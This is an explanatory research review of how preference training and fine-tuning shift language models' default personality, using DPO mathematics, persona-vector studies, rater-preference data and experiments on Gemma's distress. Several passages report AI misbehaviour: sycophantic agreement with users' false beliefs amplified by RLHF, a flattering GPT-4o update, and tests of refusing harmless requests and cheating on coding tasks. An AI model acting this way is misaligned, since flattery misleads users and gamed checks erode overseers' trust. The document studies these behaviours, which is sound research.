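Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that many different vectors have the same effect on a model's output. By their argument, steering an instruct model with a direction from a base model cannot show that both models represent the trait with that direction.

Let o(h) be the scores that a model gives to the possible next tokens when the activation at some layer is h. For a small push αv,

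o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv,

where the matrix J records how much each score changes when each entry of the activation changes. Suppose there is a vector n that the later layers ignore, so that Jn = 0. Then

J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv,

and pushing along v + n has the same effect as pushing along v. Any multiple of n would do as well, so there are infinitely many equivalent vectors.

In the imaginary model with three-entry activations, the agreeableness direction was v = (3, 4, 0). If the later layers don't use the third entry, w = (3, 4, 12) steers the model in exactly the same way, although the cosine similarity between v and w is only 25/(5 × 13) = 0.38. But the default activation h = (3, 2, 7) has a projection of 3.4 along v and (9 + 8 + 84)/13 ≈ 7.8 along w. Successful steering therefore doesn't show that a direction is the right one for measuring a model's default.

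The example may also help explain the OLMo results. If both vectors are scaled to the same length before steering, w has only 5/13 of the effect of v, because most of its length lies in the entry that has no effect on the later layers. An early direction that overlaps only partly with the mature one could likewise steer the model towards the same trait, but more weakly.

The proof applies only to small pushes, for which the linear approximation holds, and it requires a vector that doesn't change the later layers' output. J also changes with the prompt, so a vector that has no effect with one prompt may have an effect with another. To show that many directions have no effect, Venkatesh and Kurapath measured activations for 200 prompts in Llama 3.1 8B and found that they varied along about 60 directions out of 4,096 dimensions. But a direction along which these activations don't vary could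 still affect the output, and 200 activations can't vary along more than 199 directions. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not verify that the directions along which activations vary are the same as those that affect the output.

They also ran experiments on the instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B, with agreeableness as one of five traits. They built one vector from the difference of means and another from the first principal component of the same activations, then steered with each. To compare the resulting text, they used Cohen's d, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, and counted values below 0.2 as negligible. They also measured how far the next-token scores moved when they steered with the first vector, and how much further they moved when they added a perpendicular vector of equal length. For agreeableness, the results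 were:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of the two vectors | −0.33 | 0.24 |
| Difference in graded agreeableness (Cohen's d) | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Change in next-token scores from steering | 120.0 | 75.7 |
| Further change from adding a perpendicular vector | 85.0 | 64.6 |

In the first two rows, quite different vectors seem to produce equally agreeable text. This may be because the vectors changed the graded traits only a little, in which case almost any two of them would look equivalent. If their effects were large, the match would be a remarkable coincidence, because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary. The researchers could just as well have used the reverse of the second vector, which in the linear approximation would have had the opposite effect, and the sign would have had to come out right for all five traits in both models.

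The last two rows also count against strict equivalence. Adding the perpendicular vector changed the next-token scores 71% as much as steering did in Llama and 85% as much in Qwen, so the later layers clearly did not ignore it. At most, it changed aspects of the text that the agreeableness classifier didn't detect. In another test, on prompts like those used to build the vectors, adding a perpendicular vector produced differences of about d = 0.7 for agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to the classifier's high variance, but a larger standard deviation would by itself make d smaller.

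So the experiments are weaker than the mathematical argument. The best experimental evidence that several directions can steer one trait comes from Moskvoretskii and colleagues, who compared three formats for evil. The formats gave dissimilar directions, but all of them clearly increased the trait.

Transfer from a base model to its instruct version therefore supports only the conclusion that pretraining had already produced a direction that can induce the trait, and that the instruct model's later layers still respond to it. The instruct model may also have acquired other directions for the same trait. One could test this by taking the instruct model's direction, removing the part that lies along the base model's direction, and steering with the remainder. If the remainder also induces the trait, the instruct model has another way of representing it besides the base model's direction.

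Comparing default personalities requires a further check, because it uses the trait direction to read activations rather than to change them. Before measuring whether post-training made a model more agreeable, researchers should confirm that the direction separates agreeable from disagreeable text in both the base and instruct versions, including text that wasn't used to build the direction.

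## Why would preference training favour an agreeable, calm assistant?

If base models already have usable trait directions, post-training only needs data that consistently favour one end of them. Preference data can do this even if nobody sets out to make the model kind. Raters compare pairs of answers, and if they pick the warmer one somewhat more often, training makes warm answers more likely. Supervised fine-tuning could instead explain the agreeableness, because the answers the model learns to imitate may already be agreeable.

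### From pairs of answers to a change in the model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the Bradley–Terry model of choice. It gives every answer a reward r, and the probability that a rater prefers answer y⁺ to answer y⁻ is

g(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)), where g(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

DPO trains the language model on such choices directly. Let π be the model in training and π₀ the starting model, usually the one that SFT produced. For one pair, with y⁺ preferred and y⁻ rejected, the loss is

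L = −log g(m), where m = β log[π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − β log[π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)].

The margin m measures how much more the model has raised the probability of the preferred answer than that of the rejected one. To reduce the loss, training moves the parameters in the direction

−∇L = β · g(−m) · [∇log π(y⁺) − ∇log π(y⁻)].

The bracket makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. The weight g(−m) starts at 0.5, when m is 0, and falls to 0.12 when m reaches 2, so pairs the model already orders correctly count for less.

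What the two answers in a pair share largely cancels in the bracket, leaving their differences, which may include a kinder tone, another example or a different opening word. Most of these features appear in the preferred answer in some pairs and the rejected answer in others, so their effects tend to cancel over the whole dataset. If a feature appears mostly in preferred answers, its effect accumulates.

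Suppose each preference pair pushes the model 0.1 units towards warmth and also pushes it in an unrelated direction by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. In a single pair, the random push is typically about ten times as large as the push towards warmth. After 10,000 pairs, the pushes towards warmth add up to 1,000, while the random ones typically add up to √10,000 = 100. This calculation assumes that the pairs are independent and equally weighted, which is roughly right early in training. The same argument applies to any consistent difference, such as length.

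### How far a mild preference can move the average

Rafailov and colleagues give the exact solution to the objective that RLHF and DPO share, the average reward minus β times the divergence from the starting model:

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β).

The ideal trained model therefore reweights the starting model's answers, multiplying the probability of each by a factor that grows with its reward.

Now give each answer a warmth score s. Suppose that the scores of the starting model's answers follow a normal curve with mean μ and variance σ², and that the reward is w times s plus parts unrelated to warmth. Reweighting gives

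e^(−(s − μ)²/2σ²) · e^(ws/β) ∝ e^(−(s − μ − wσ²/β)²/2σ²).

This is another normal curve with the same variance, but its mean has moved by

wσ²/β.

With w = 0.5, σ = 1 and β = 0.25, an answer one unit warmer than its rival wins only g(0.5) = 62% of comparisons. Even this mild preference means that training raises mean warmth by 0.5 × 1/0.25 = 2 standard deviations. Only about 2% of the starting model's answers were at least as warm as the trained model's average answer.

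The shift is large because the penalty is very small for small moves. Moving the mean by k units raises the average reward by wk and adds a penalty of βk²/(2σ²). In the example, the net gain is 0.5k − 0.125k², which rises until k = 2. Even at that point, raters would choose the trained model's answer over the starting model's in only about 71% of pairs. A developer who looked only at this win rate could underestimate how much the model's character had changed.

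The formula also shows that preference training can't move the mean if the starting model's answers never vary in warmth (σ² = 0), because reweighting can't produce an answer that the starting model never gives. The variance stays the same because the formula assumes a normal curve. If answers are instead either warm or cold, the same w and β multiply the odds of a warm answer by e², or about 7.4. A model that was warm half the time becomes warm 88% of the time, so its answers also become more uniform. One that was warm 1% of the time reaches only 7%.

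In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a more general result that does not assume a normal curve. When training pressure is weak, the average of any measurable behaviour changes by approximately that behaviour's covariance with the reward across the starting model's own answers, divided by the penalty strength β. Their formula multiplies by β instead, because they use the symbol for the inverse of the penalty strength.

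A model can therefore become warmer even if raters don't care about warmth. Suppose they reward only length, with w = 0.5 and β = 0.25 as before, and length and warmth both have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.4. If both follow normal curves, average warmth rises by 0.4 × 0.5/0.25 = 0.8 standard deviations, because longer answers also tend to be warmer.

These results describe the best solution to the objective. Real training has limited data and stops after a fixed number of steps, so it may end well short of that solution.

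### From probabilities to activations

The mathematics so far concerns which answers a model gives. *MetaSteer* (2026) connects it to activations by treating DPO as a form of steering. Consider one prompt and two candidate next tokens, such as "Sure" and "No". A language model scores each token by multiplying its final activation h with an output vector for that token, so

log π(y⁺) − log π(y⁻) = h · v,

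where v is the output vector of the preferred token minus that of the rejected one. The quickest way to widen the gap is to push h along v. By a local linear approximation, DPO then changes the activation from h to roughly h + αd for some fixed direction d, which has the same form as steering.

The equation for the gap is exact, but it covers only one pair of tokens and the activation just before the output. A full answer contains many tokens, each with its own v, and researchers usually measure personality in the middle layers. A single d would describe the whole change only if the pushes from different prompts had largely the same direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) examines a similar condition for ordinary steering vectors. The average of the differences between paired activations represents them well only when they point in similar directions,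 and it then tends to steer reliably.

A single vector can evidently encode some preferences. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) trained a vector with a loss derived from DPO, leaving the model's weights unchanged. The preferred answers sought a relationship with the user and the rejected ones avoided it. The researchers randomly added or subtracted the vector during training so that it could steer the model towards either kind of answer. This doesn't show that ordinary DPO, which can change all the weights, arrives at a similar solution.

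Evidence from supervised fine-tuning suggests that a model can learn a consistent signal in its training data as a direction in its activations. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), a "teacher" model wrote number sequences while a system prompt gave it some trait, and a "student" model trained on these sequences. Over the first 1,000 training steps, the student's activations shifted increasingly along the teacher's direction for that trait. When the teacher had a neutral prompt, the similarity between the student's shift and the trait direction stayed at about 0.1. Number sequences contain no kind words or friendly greetings, so the student can't have learned the direction from obvious vocabulary.

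### Shifts along persona vectors during fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues measured such shifts in *Persona Vectors*. They fine-tuned the instruct versions of Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on datasets meant to produce evil, sycophancy or hallucination (made-up facts), and on others with mistakes in areas such as medicine and mathematics. For each model, they averaged the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer, and computed

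shift = (h_after − h_before) · u,

where u is the trait's unit direction. Because they measured before the model had written anything, the wording of its answers could not affect the result.

The shift along a trait's direction correlated with how strongly the fine-tuned models' answers showed that trait, at 0.76 to 0.97. Shifts along other traits' directions also correlated with how strongly the answers showed it, at 0.34 to 0.86. A shift along one direction is therefore good evidence that the model's character has changed, but weaker evidence of which trait has changed.

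Chen and colleagues could also predict the shift before training. For each example, they took the average activation over the training answer, subtracted the average over the model's own answer to the same prompt, and projected the difference onto the trait direction. Datasets with larger average projections produced larger changes in the trait. The subtraction matters because training on a polite answer changes a model little if it would have been just as polite anyway.

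These experiments used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), began with instruct models and did not cover the Big Five. They show that training data can shift a model's default personality along a trait direction, but not that base models became agreeable assistants this way. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) extends the method by projecting activations onto seven trait directions at every SFT checkpoint. Taking the same measurements during preference training would show when any movement towards agreeableness occurs.

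The results are less clear-cut in an experiment that started from a base model. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base separately on 24 traits and measured how each fine-tuning shifted the model's average activation on 50 neutral prompts. The shifts had positive cosine similarity for all 276 pairs of traits, including behavioural opposites such as caring for humans and acquiring resources. A component common to all the fine-tuned models accounted for about half the length of each shift. With this component removed, the shifts for behavioural opposites still pointed no more strongly in opposite directions than those for random pairs.

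So a base model could move along an agreeableness direction partly because any fine-tuning moves it that way. The neutral prompts may also have hidden some differences, since a caring model and a power-seeking one could well have similar activations when the prompt doesn't involve people or power.

### Warmth in preference data

The mechanism favours agreeable answers only if raters do. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, examined human choices in three datasets. MultiPref has ratings from experts and non-experts, Chatbot Arena collects votes from the public, and PRISM covers controversial and value-laden conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged which answer in each pair showed more of a trait, and the researchers compared its judgments with the human choices. Converted from their agreement scores into percentages, the results show how often people chose the answer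 with more of the trait, leaving out pairs in which the answers did not differ:

| Trait | MultiPref | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendlier | 71% | 53% | 62% |
| More empathetic | 73% | 54% | 64% |
| Expresses more emotion | 72% | 58% | 50% |
| More confident | 65% | 62% | 61% |
| Longer | 68% | 58% | 64% |
| Agrees more with the user | 52% | 66% | 56% |
| Agrees even when the user is wrong | 32% | 65% | 46% |

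In MultiPref and PRISM, people preferred friendly and empathetic answers at rates similar to the 62% in the worked example. In Chatbot Arena, people barely preferred them, so training on its votes would do much less to make a model warm.

None of this shows that people chose the answers for their warmth. Findeis and colleagues stress that their scores are correlations, and the answers differed in length in about 95% of pairs, so friendly answers may have won partly because they were longer. The reason they won doesn't change the direction of training, as the covariance result shows, but it affects what would happen if a developer corrected the ratings for length. Tone is also hard to judge. Two of the researchers labelled a sample and agreed only slightly more often than chance on whether the answers in a pair differed in politeness.

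*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) reviews other studies that point to similar side influences. It reports that models that imitate human judgments favour longer answers, and that people judge assertive answers to be more factual than they are.

Averaging preferences also hides the people who want the opposite. *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (2026) distinguishes a preference for warm, relaxed answers with some humour from one for a professional assistant that makes no small talk and doesn't pretend to be human. If 70% of raters have w = 0.5 for warmth and 30% have w = −0.5, an answer one unit warmer wins 55% of comparisons overall, equivalent to a combined w of about 0.2. With β = 0.25, the model's mean warmth still rises by about 0.8 standard deviations, including for the 30% who prefer less warmth.

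### Is there a reward for calm?

There is much less evidence that raters reward emotional stability. Findeis and colleagues did not include calm or anxiety among their 40 traits. The closest trait was confidence, which people preferred in all three datasets. People in MultiPref preferred responses that expressed more emotion, but this is weak evidence against a preference for calm, because emotion in an assistant's answer is more often sympathy or enthusiasm than distress.

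Preference training may also do little to make a model calmer. If an SFT model gives an anxious answer 1% of the time, dividing the odds of such answers by 7.4 lowers their share only to about 0.14%, so the average level of anxiety hardly changes. Preference training can make a model much calmer only if the SFT model is often anxious, and in the Llama 2 model that Lee and colleagues followed, neuroticism had already fallen at SFT.

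Hollowell reports how emotion readings in Gemma 2 changed over all stages of post-training combined, so the changes can't be attributed to preference training alone. In the 27B version, the ten emotions that fell most included "regretful", "guilty", "self-critical" and "sorry", which is consistent with a decrease in neuroticism. However, "sympathetic" was also among the ten, which would be surprising if the model was becoming warmer. The shifts in the smaller versions correlated with those in the 27B version at only 0.17 and 0.23. A general reward for calm should have produced a more consistent pattern.

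### What reward models inherit

Developers usually build the reward model for RLHF from an existing language model, so it may keep some of that model's leanings. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested ten leading reward models based on Llama or Gemma. They had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

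Gemma-based reward models ranked words for communion (love, family, friendship) higher than Llama-based ones did, while the Llama-based ones ranked words for agency (freedom, success, ability) higher. The same difference appeared in the token probabilities of the Gemma and Llama instruct models and their base models.

To separate the influence of the preference data from that of the underlying model, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from instruct versions of Gemma and Llama, using the same data and settings. The gap between the Gemma-based and Llama-based models narrowed early in training, then levelled off about a third of the way through. Reducing it substantially took roughly 100,000 preference pairs. Two reward models from another team, trained with a method that preserves more of the original language model, still differed clearly after more than 630,000 pairs.

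Communion is the closest of these values to agreeableness, so the effective w for warmth probably depends on the base model as well as the raters. Llama-based reward models don't necessarily favour cold assistants, since their ten highest-scoring tokens included an average of 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, compared with five and none for Gemma. One-word answers are also weak evidence about tone, because a curt reply can still praise love.

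### Agreeableness without agreement

Sycophancy differs from agreeableness, though sycophantic answers are usually pleasant. A model can be agreeable without being sycophantic by correcting someone kindly ("I can see why it looks that way, but the total is 412"). It can also be sycophantic without being friendly, by confirming a false claim with a bare "Yes". In MultiPref, people chose the friendlier answer 71% of the time, but chose the answer that agreed with a mistaken user only 32% of the time. In Chatbot Arena, people had little preference for friendliness but clearly preferred agreement, even with mistakes. However, only 2% to 5% of pairs in the three datasets differed in agreement with a mistaken user, while 30% to 41% differed in friendliness.

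Shapira and colleagues suggest that the bias towards agreement should be stronger when the person who writes a prompt also rates the answers, because raters may favour answers that match their own beliefs. Results from Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own questions, fit this idea. But PRISM participants also wrote their own prompts, and they favoured agreement much less strongly.

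Shapira and colleagues tested what reward models favour by adding a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The endorsing answers had the higher average reward on about 30% to 40% of the questions. Corrections did better on most questions, so these reward models had no general preference for agreement.

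They also tested whether these gaps predict a change in behaviour. Instead of training, they sampled several answers from an SFT model and kept the one with the highest reward. Sampling more answers made the selected answer sycophantic more often on questions where endorsing answers had the higher average reward, and less often on the others. An RLHF-trained version was more sycophantic overall than the SFT model. This can happen even when corrections have the higher average reward on most questions, because the size of each change also depends on the reward gap and on how much the starting model's answers vary between endorsing and correcting.

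Their proposed remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward only when an answer endorses a false belief. In principle, this would reduce sycophancy without reducing warmth, but it needs a reliable way to detect agreement, and the paper does not test the remedy in training. In activations, too, a shift along a sycophancy direction, which Chen and colleagues did study, can't be treated as a shift along an agreeableness direction.

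### Imitation may do more of the work

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) compared the contributions of SFT and preference training. They trained base versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 with 3 to 8 billion parameters and repeatedly had them answer 550 questions on 11 contested topics, including immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

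Most of the change came from SFT, much of it early in training. Training on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised Llama 3 3B's probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, and this probability was close to its peak after 9% of the training steps. Training on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, instead raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. The models largely adopted the stance of their training data, since 72% of the relevant WildChat answers were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

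Preference training on two popular datasets then changed the models' stances little. In the detailed UltraFeedback results, most stance probabilities changed by 0.13 or less, though one, on climate change, rose by 0.27. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small changes to the data, in which the preferred and rejected answers usually took similar stances and differed mainly in length, tone and writing style. When they built pairs with opposite stances, DPO raised support for immigration by 0.53 in a model that already leaned that way. When the preferred answers opposed the model's leaning, DPO moved its stance only part of the way towards them.

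This study concerns opinions rather than personality, and its evidence is behavioural. But its explanation fits the accumulation argument well, because a stance cancels out when both answers in a pair share it, while differences in tone could accumulate across pairs. Preference training might therefore change a model's manner while barely changing its opinions. The finding that DPO weakened steering towards harmful traits in OLMo is compatible with this.

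Some results don't match the simple formula. A larger β reduced the drift with PPO, a common algorithm for RLHF, as wσ²/β predicts, but Bhatia and colleagues report that it increased the drift with DPO. This is possibly because β also multiplies the DPO gradient, so a larger value could speed up early learning, and a run that stops early may never reach the point where the penalty dominates. PPO also barely moved the models, even on the pairs with opposite stances. The shift of two standard deviations in the worked example is therefore a prediction about the best solution, and an actual training run may move a model much less.

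SFT pulls the model towards the average of its example answers, so the model should become about as warm as they are. Preference training has no such target, so it can keep increasing the model's warmth, past that of nearly all the answers that raters saw, until the penalty outweighs the gain. Even if SFT has already made a model agreeable, preference training could explain why it became more agreeable than its SFT examples.

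### Warmth by design and by accident

Developers also train personality deliberately. Lambert, in *An Introduction to Character Training*, quotes Anthropic's statement that Claude 3 was its first model with a dedicated "character training" stage, which aimed at traits such as curiosity, open-mindedness and thoughtfulness. Amanda Askell of Anthropic explained in an interview that researchers wrote descriptions of the traits. The model then generated relevant user messages, answered them and, without any human ratings, ranked its own answers by how well they fitted the traits.

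In terms of the DPO gradient, the developer here chooses how preferred answers consistently differ from rejected ones, instead of leaving that to raters' tastes. If "warmth" is on the list, the preferred answer should be the warmer one in nearly every relevant pair, which is a much stronger signal than a 62% preference. A later Anthropic document, which the company confirmed using in supervised training, includes "warmth and care" for people among Claude's traits.

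*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch, Lambert and Hubinger, 2025) made public a version of this process that combines written descriptions of a character with DPO on pairs of answers and SFT on text in which the model reflects on itself. To measure the effect, the researchers repeatedly had a model choose one of two traits and answer without naming its choice, and a judge identified the trait from the answer. Elo ratings from 25,000 answers showed that the model's preferences among about 150 traits had become stronger. When told to stop playing a role, the trained models also kept their characters more reliably than models given a character only through a system prompt.

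A model can develop a trait that nobody chose, as GPT-4o did after an update in April 2025. OpenAI had tuned the model partly on users' thumbs-up ratings, and it became so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days. According to Lambert, the tests before release and the trials with users both missed the problem.

For most assistants, outsiders can't tell how much each influence contributed to the default personality. A developer may ask for warmth in its written aims, train on example answers from an earlier assistant that was already warm, and then train on ratings that favour friendly replies. All three would move the default in the same direction, and comparing only the base model and the finished assistant can't separate their effects.

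## Does post-training always make a model calmer and more agreeable?

Post-training does not always make a model calmer. The clearest exception is Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, whose instruct version expresses more distress than its base version. In the same experiments, post-training reduced expressed distress in Qwen and OLMo. Most of this evidence is behavioural. It concerns frustration and despair, which are part of neuroticism, and has much less bearing on agreeableness.

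### Rejecting every answer

Soligo and colleagues gave nine instruct models tasks and rejected every answer. One puzzle was to make 156 from the numbers 4, 6, 25 and 100 without passing through 150. It has no solution, but the researchers told the models it did. Other conversations began with simple questions, such as the capital of France, or with real user requests from WildChat. Most rejections were neutral ("No, that's not right. Try again."), but some were aggressive, disappointed or sarcastic. The conversations lasted three to eight turns.

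Each model wrote 4,000 responses. Claude Sonnet 4 picked out the most negative phrase in each and rated it from 0 to 10. "I give up" would score 3 or 4, and a score of 5 or more counted as high frustration. Long, repeated attempts at a puzzle did not count unless the language was openly emotional. When GPT-5 mini rescored 260 responses, 78% of its ratings were within one point of Claude's.

More than 70% of Gemma 27B's eight-turn conversations reached high frustration, compared with less than 1% for every non-Google model tested. Gemma's average score rose from 1.5 at the first turn to 5.5 at the eighth, and its worst answers became incoherent, with pleas and rows of crying emojis. Google's Gemini 2.5 models were also harshly self-critical but stayed coherent. Microsoft's Phi-4 Multimodal showed frustration too. In an earlier version of the test, 20% of its fifth-turn answers reached high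 frustration, compared with 34% of Gemma's.

Gemma's distressed answers were still deferential, typically agreeing that the user was absolutely right and then apologising at length. Soligo and colleagues also had Claude try to provoke anger, fear, depression and frustration in open-ended conversations, and Gemma scored highest on all but anger. In Big Five terms, this looks like high neuroticism without low agreeableness.

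Failure alone did not produce the distress. When the researchers replaced the rejections with remarks such as "Okay" or "Go on", Gemma's average frustration score stayed at about 1.7 on the puzzles, though it still hadn't solved them. When they kept the rejections but hid Gemma's earlier answers, about 14% of its puzzle answers reached high frustration by the fifth turn, compared with roughly 80% in the full set-up. The distress therefore seems to build up because criticism leads Gemma to apologize, and having that apology in the context makes a more desperate one more likely.

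Some readers of a post by Soligo and colleagues suggested that Google had trained Gemma too heavily to please its users. This would explain why rejection affects Gemma more than failure does, but the experiments don't test it.

### What changed between base and instruct

Base models can't take this test directly, so Soligo and colleagues used the prefilling method described earlier, in which every model continues the same openings, taken from distressed answers by Gemma. They cut the puzzle answers either at a neutral point or where emotional language began, and the answers to ordinary questions only where emotional language began.

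The three base models were broadly alike. On the puzzles, none averaged more than 1.5. On the ordinary questions, high frustration appeared in 5% of continuations from base Qwen, 8% from base Gemma and 14% from base OLMo. OLMo's instruct version was nonetheless among the calmest in the rejection tests.

Instruct Gemma reached high frustration in 6% of continuations from the neutral openings, compared with 2% for base Gemma. The rate was 0% for instruct Qwen and instruct OLMo.

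The size of Gemma's increase is uncertain. The two percentages correspond to about 30 and 10 continuations out of 500, and all 500 came from ten openings, so one or two openings could account for much of the difference. The openings also came from conversations in which instruct Gemma had become distressed, and the researchers paraphrased only the final answer in each. This may have made distress more likely in instruct Gemma than in the other models. The direction of the change is more certain, because post-training increased frustration in Gemma and reduced it in Qwen and OLMo across all three kinds of opening.

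### Calming Gemma with 280 pairs

Reassurance in the prompt only partly reduced Gemma's frustration. Telling the model that it was naturally calm, and that proving a puzzle impossible would also count as success, lowered its average frustration score in three-turn conversations from 4.3 to 2. But 10.5% of its answers still reached high frustration.

Soligo and colleagues then used the calmest of these answers as training data, leaving out the reassurance. They built 280 preference pairs in which a calm answer (scored 0 or 1) was preferred to a frustrated one (3 or more). A single pass of DPO on them cut the share of high-frustration responses from 35% to 0.3%, averaged over the test conditions. All the pairs were about number puzzles, but Gemma also expressed less distress on ordinary questions. Its scores on tests of mathematics, science and emotional understanding did not fall.

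In theory, even a mild preference for calm could produce such a change, partly because about 65% of Gemma's responses were already below the high-frustration threshold. If every answer is either calm or frustrated, the ideal solution to the DPO objective multiplies the odds of a calm answer by

e^(w/β),

where w is the extra reward for calm. Going from 35% to 0.3% multiplies these odds by about 180, or e^5.2. With the β of 0.1 that the researchers used, w needs to be only 0.52, which corresponds to preferring the calm answer in 63% of comparisons. In the actual data, the calm answer won every time.

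Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 650 calm answers, mixed with 500 ordinary examples, did not reduce the distress. A second set of calm answers, written in the style of an enthusiastic teacher, slightly increased it. The teacher-style model also wrote longer answers, averaging 1,074 words in one test compared with 447 originally, and Soligo and colleagues suspect that the extra text left more room for emotional language. DPO also has an advantage here because it directly makes the frustrated answers less likely, whereas SFT only makes the calm ones more likely. But SFT caused most of the change in Bhatia and colleagues' study of political opinions, so neither stage always has more influence.

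The repair has limits. Gemma's preferred answers were still very apologetic, and one that the judge scored 0 contains "I feel terrible for leading you on a wild goose chase". The repaired model also had trouble recovering when the researchers had it continue extremely distressed answers. 38% of its continuations still showed high frustration, about the same as for base Gemma.

### A changed internal state or only changed wording?

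DPO might have taught Gemma to avoid emotional words without changing its internal representations of emotion. To check, Soligo and colleagues listed about 1,200 tokens that name or describe anger, surprise, disgust, joy, fear or sadness. At each layer, they converted the activation into scores for all possible next tokens, as though that layer were the last. They expressed each emotion token's score in standard deviations from its average on ordinary chats, then averaged these values within each emotion. They also removed the rise and fall shared by all tokens.

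The researchers ran the original instruct model and the repaired one on the same frustrated responses. In one long conversation, anger in the original model averaged 0.6 standard deviations above normal by the end of the first turn, and sadness later took its place. In the repaired model, neither exceeded 0.2. Across 12 conversations, negative emotions in the middle layers peaked at about 1.5 in the original model and 0.5 in the repaired one. In the original model, these emotions were already elevated 20 to 40 tokens before the first emotional expression.

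The repair therefore changed more than Gemma's wording. Both models processed the same text, so the difference between them can't come from the text's vocabulary, which is the confound that *World Properties without World Models* tested.

Training only layers 30 to 35 of Gemma's 62 with DPO worked nearly as well as training all of them, while training only layers from 40 onwards had little effect. Soligo and colleagues take this as further evidence that DPO acted on internal emotions. It is weaker evidence than the measurements on shared text, because late layers may be unable to change the tone of a whole answer.

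"Internal state" here means how strongly an activation favours emotional words, not a lasting mood, so the measure can't separate an emotion from a tendency to write about one. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion vectors mostly reflect the current or upcoming phrase, and found no persistent neural activity that holds an emotional state for the assistant. Emotion readings just before Claude's answer did predict the emotions in the answer, with a correlation of 0.87. Gemma may work similarly, with its earlier answers carrying the distress from one turn to the next, which would explain why hiding those answers helped so much.

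These internal measurements compare instruct Gemma with its repaired version, not with base Gemma, so they don't show whether Google's post-training had moved Gemma's activations towards distress. They also don't use a Big Five direction.

### Which part of the recipe matters?

Google has not published enough about Gemma's post-training for outsiders to identify the cause. However, Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) reports that base versions of the newer Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, trained only on the usual SFT data, closely matched the finished models on tests of behaviors such as refusing harmless requests and cheating on coding tasks. The team does not extend this finding to other model families.

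A follow-up, Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* (2026), applied a version of the rejection test. Gemini 3 Flash expressed distress after SFT alone. The team then trained the Gemini 3 Flash base model on 10,000 prompts from OLMo 3's SFT data, using answers from several teacher models. Distress fell by similar amounts whichever model had written the answers. Something about Gemini's own SFT prompts, or the answers to them, therefore seems to encourage distress.

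The starting model mattered too. OLMo's base model, trained on OLMo's data, expressed significantly less distress than Gemini's base model trained on the same kind of data. This qualifies the finding that base models are alike, since models that respond similarly to prefilled text could still differ in how easily SFT makes them calm.

Distress can also pass from one model family to another. Conmy (2026), in *Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits*, trained Qwen3.5-9B-Base on Gemma 3 27B's answers to 20,000 ordinary prompts, after removing every answer in which a judge found any negative emotion. In the rejection test, this model still expressed more distress than one trained on Llama's answers, though far less than Gemma. Stricter filtering removed about twice as many answers but lowered the model's average distress score only from 0.68 to 0.63 out of 10.

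When Conmy removed answers that mentioned Gemma or Google, the student stopped identifying as Gemma but remained just as distressed. This rules out the explanation that it was distressed because it identified as Gemma and imitated Gemma's reputation. The choice of teacher clearly mattered in this experiment but hardly mattered in Google DeepMind's, perhaps because Gemma 3 is an unusually distressed teacher or because the two students started from different base models. A developer who trains a model on another model's answers could therefore pass on that model's emotional habits even if none of the answers show distress.

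### A single Llama pair

Jeong (2026), in *MTI*, measured the "temperament" of ten small models by scoring their behaviour automatically. Only one was a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, which Jeong compared with its instruct version. The last column gives the range among all nine post-trained models:

| Measure | Llama base | Llama instruct | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactivity (how much answers change with context) | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.11–0.44 |
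| Compliance (giving up an opinion under pressure) | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00–1.00 |
| Sociality (attention to people's feelings) | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.13–0.38 |
| Resilience (quality of answers under stress) | 0.54 | 0.95 | 0.75–0.97 |

Sociality is the closest of these to agreeableness, and it barely changed. Jeong suggests that pretraining may largely determine it, but presents this as a hypothesis because the evidence comes from one pair. The measure is also crude. It counts words such as "support", "team" and "morale", so a model can score points by repeating a prompt that mentions a tired team with low morale.

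The rise in resilience doesn't mean that Llama became calmer. Jeong measured resilience by comparing the quality of answers to normal prompts with that of answers to prompts that were overloaded, contradictory or based on false premises. Almost all the improvement came from the overloaded and contradictory prompts. The score for overloaded prompts rose from 0.17 to 0.94, probably because the instruct model is better at following complicated requests. The score for false premises fell slightly, from 1.00 to 0.97. Gemma 3 4B, a smaller relative of the distressed 27B model, scored 0.97 on resilience, so a model can do very well on this measure even if its family is prone to distress.

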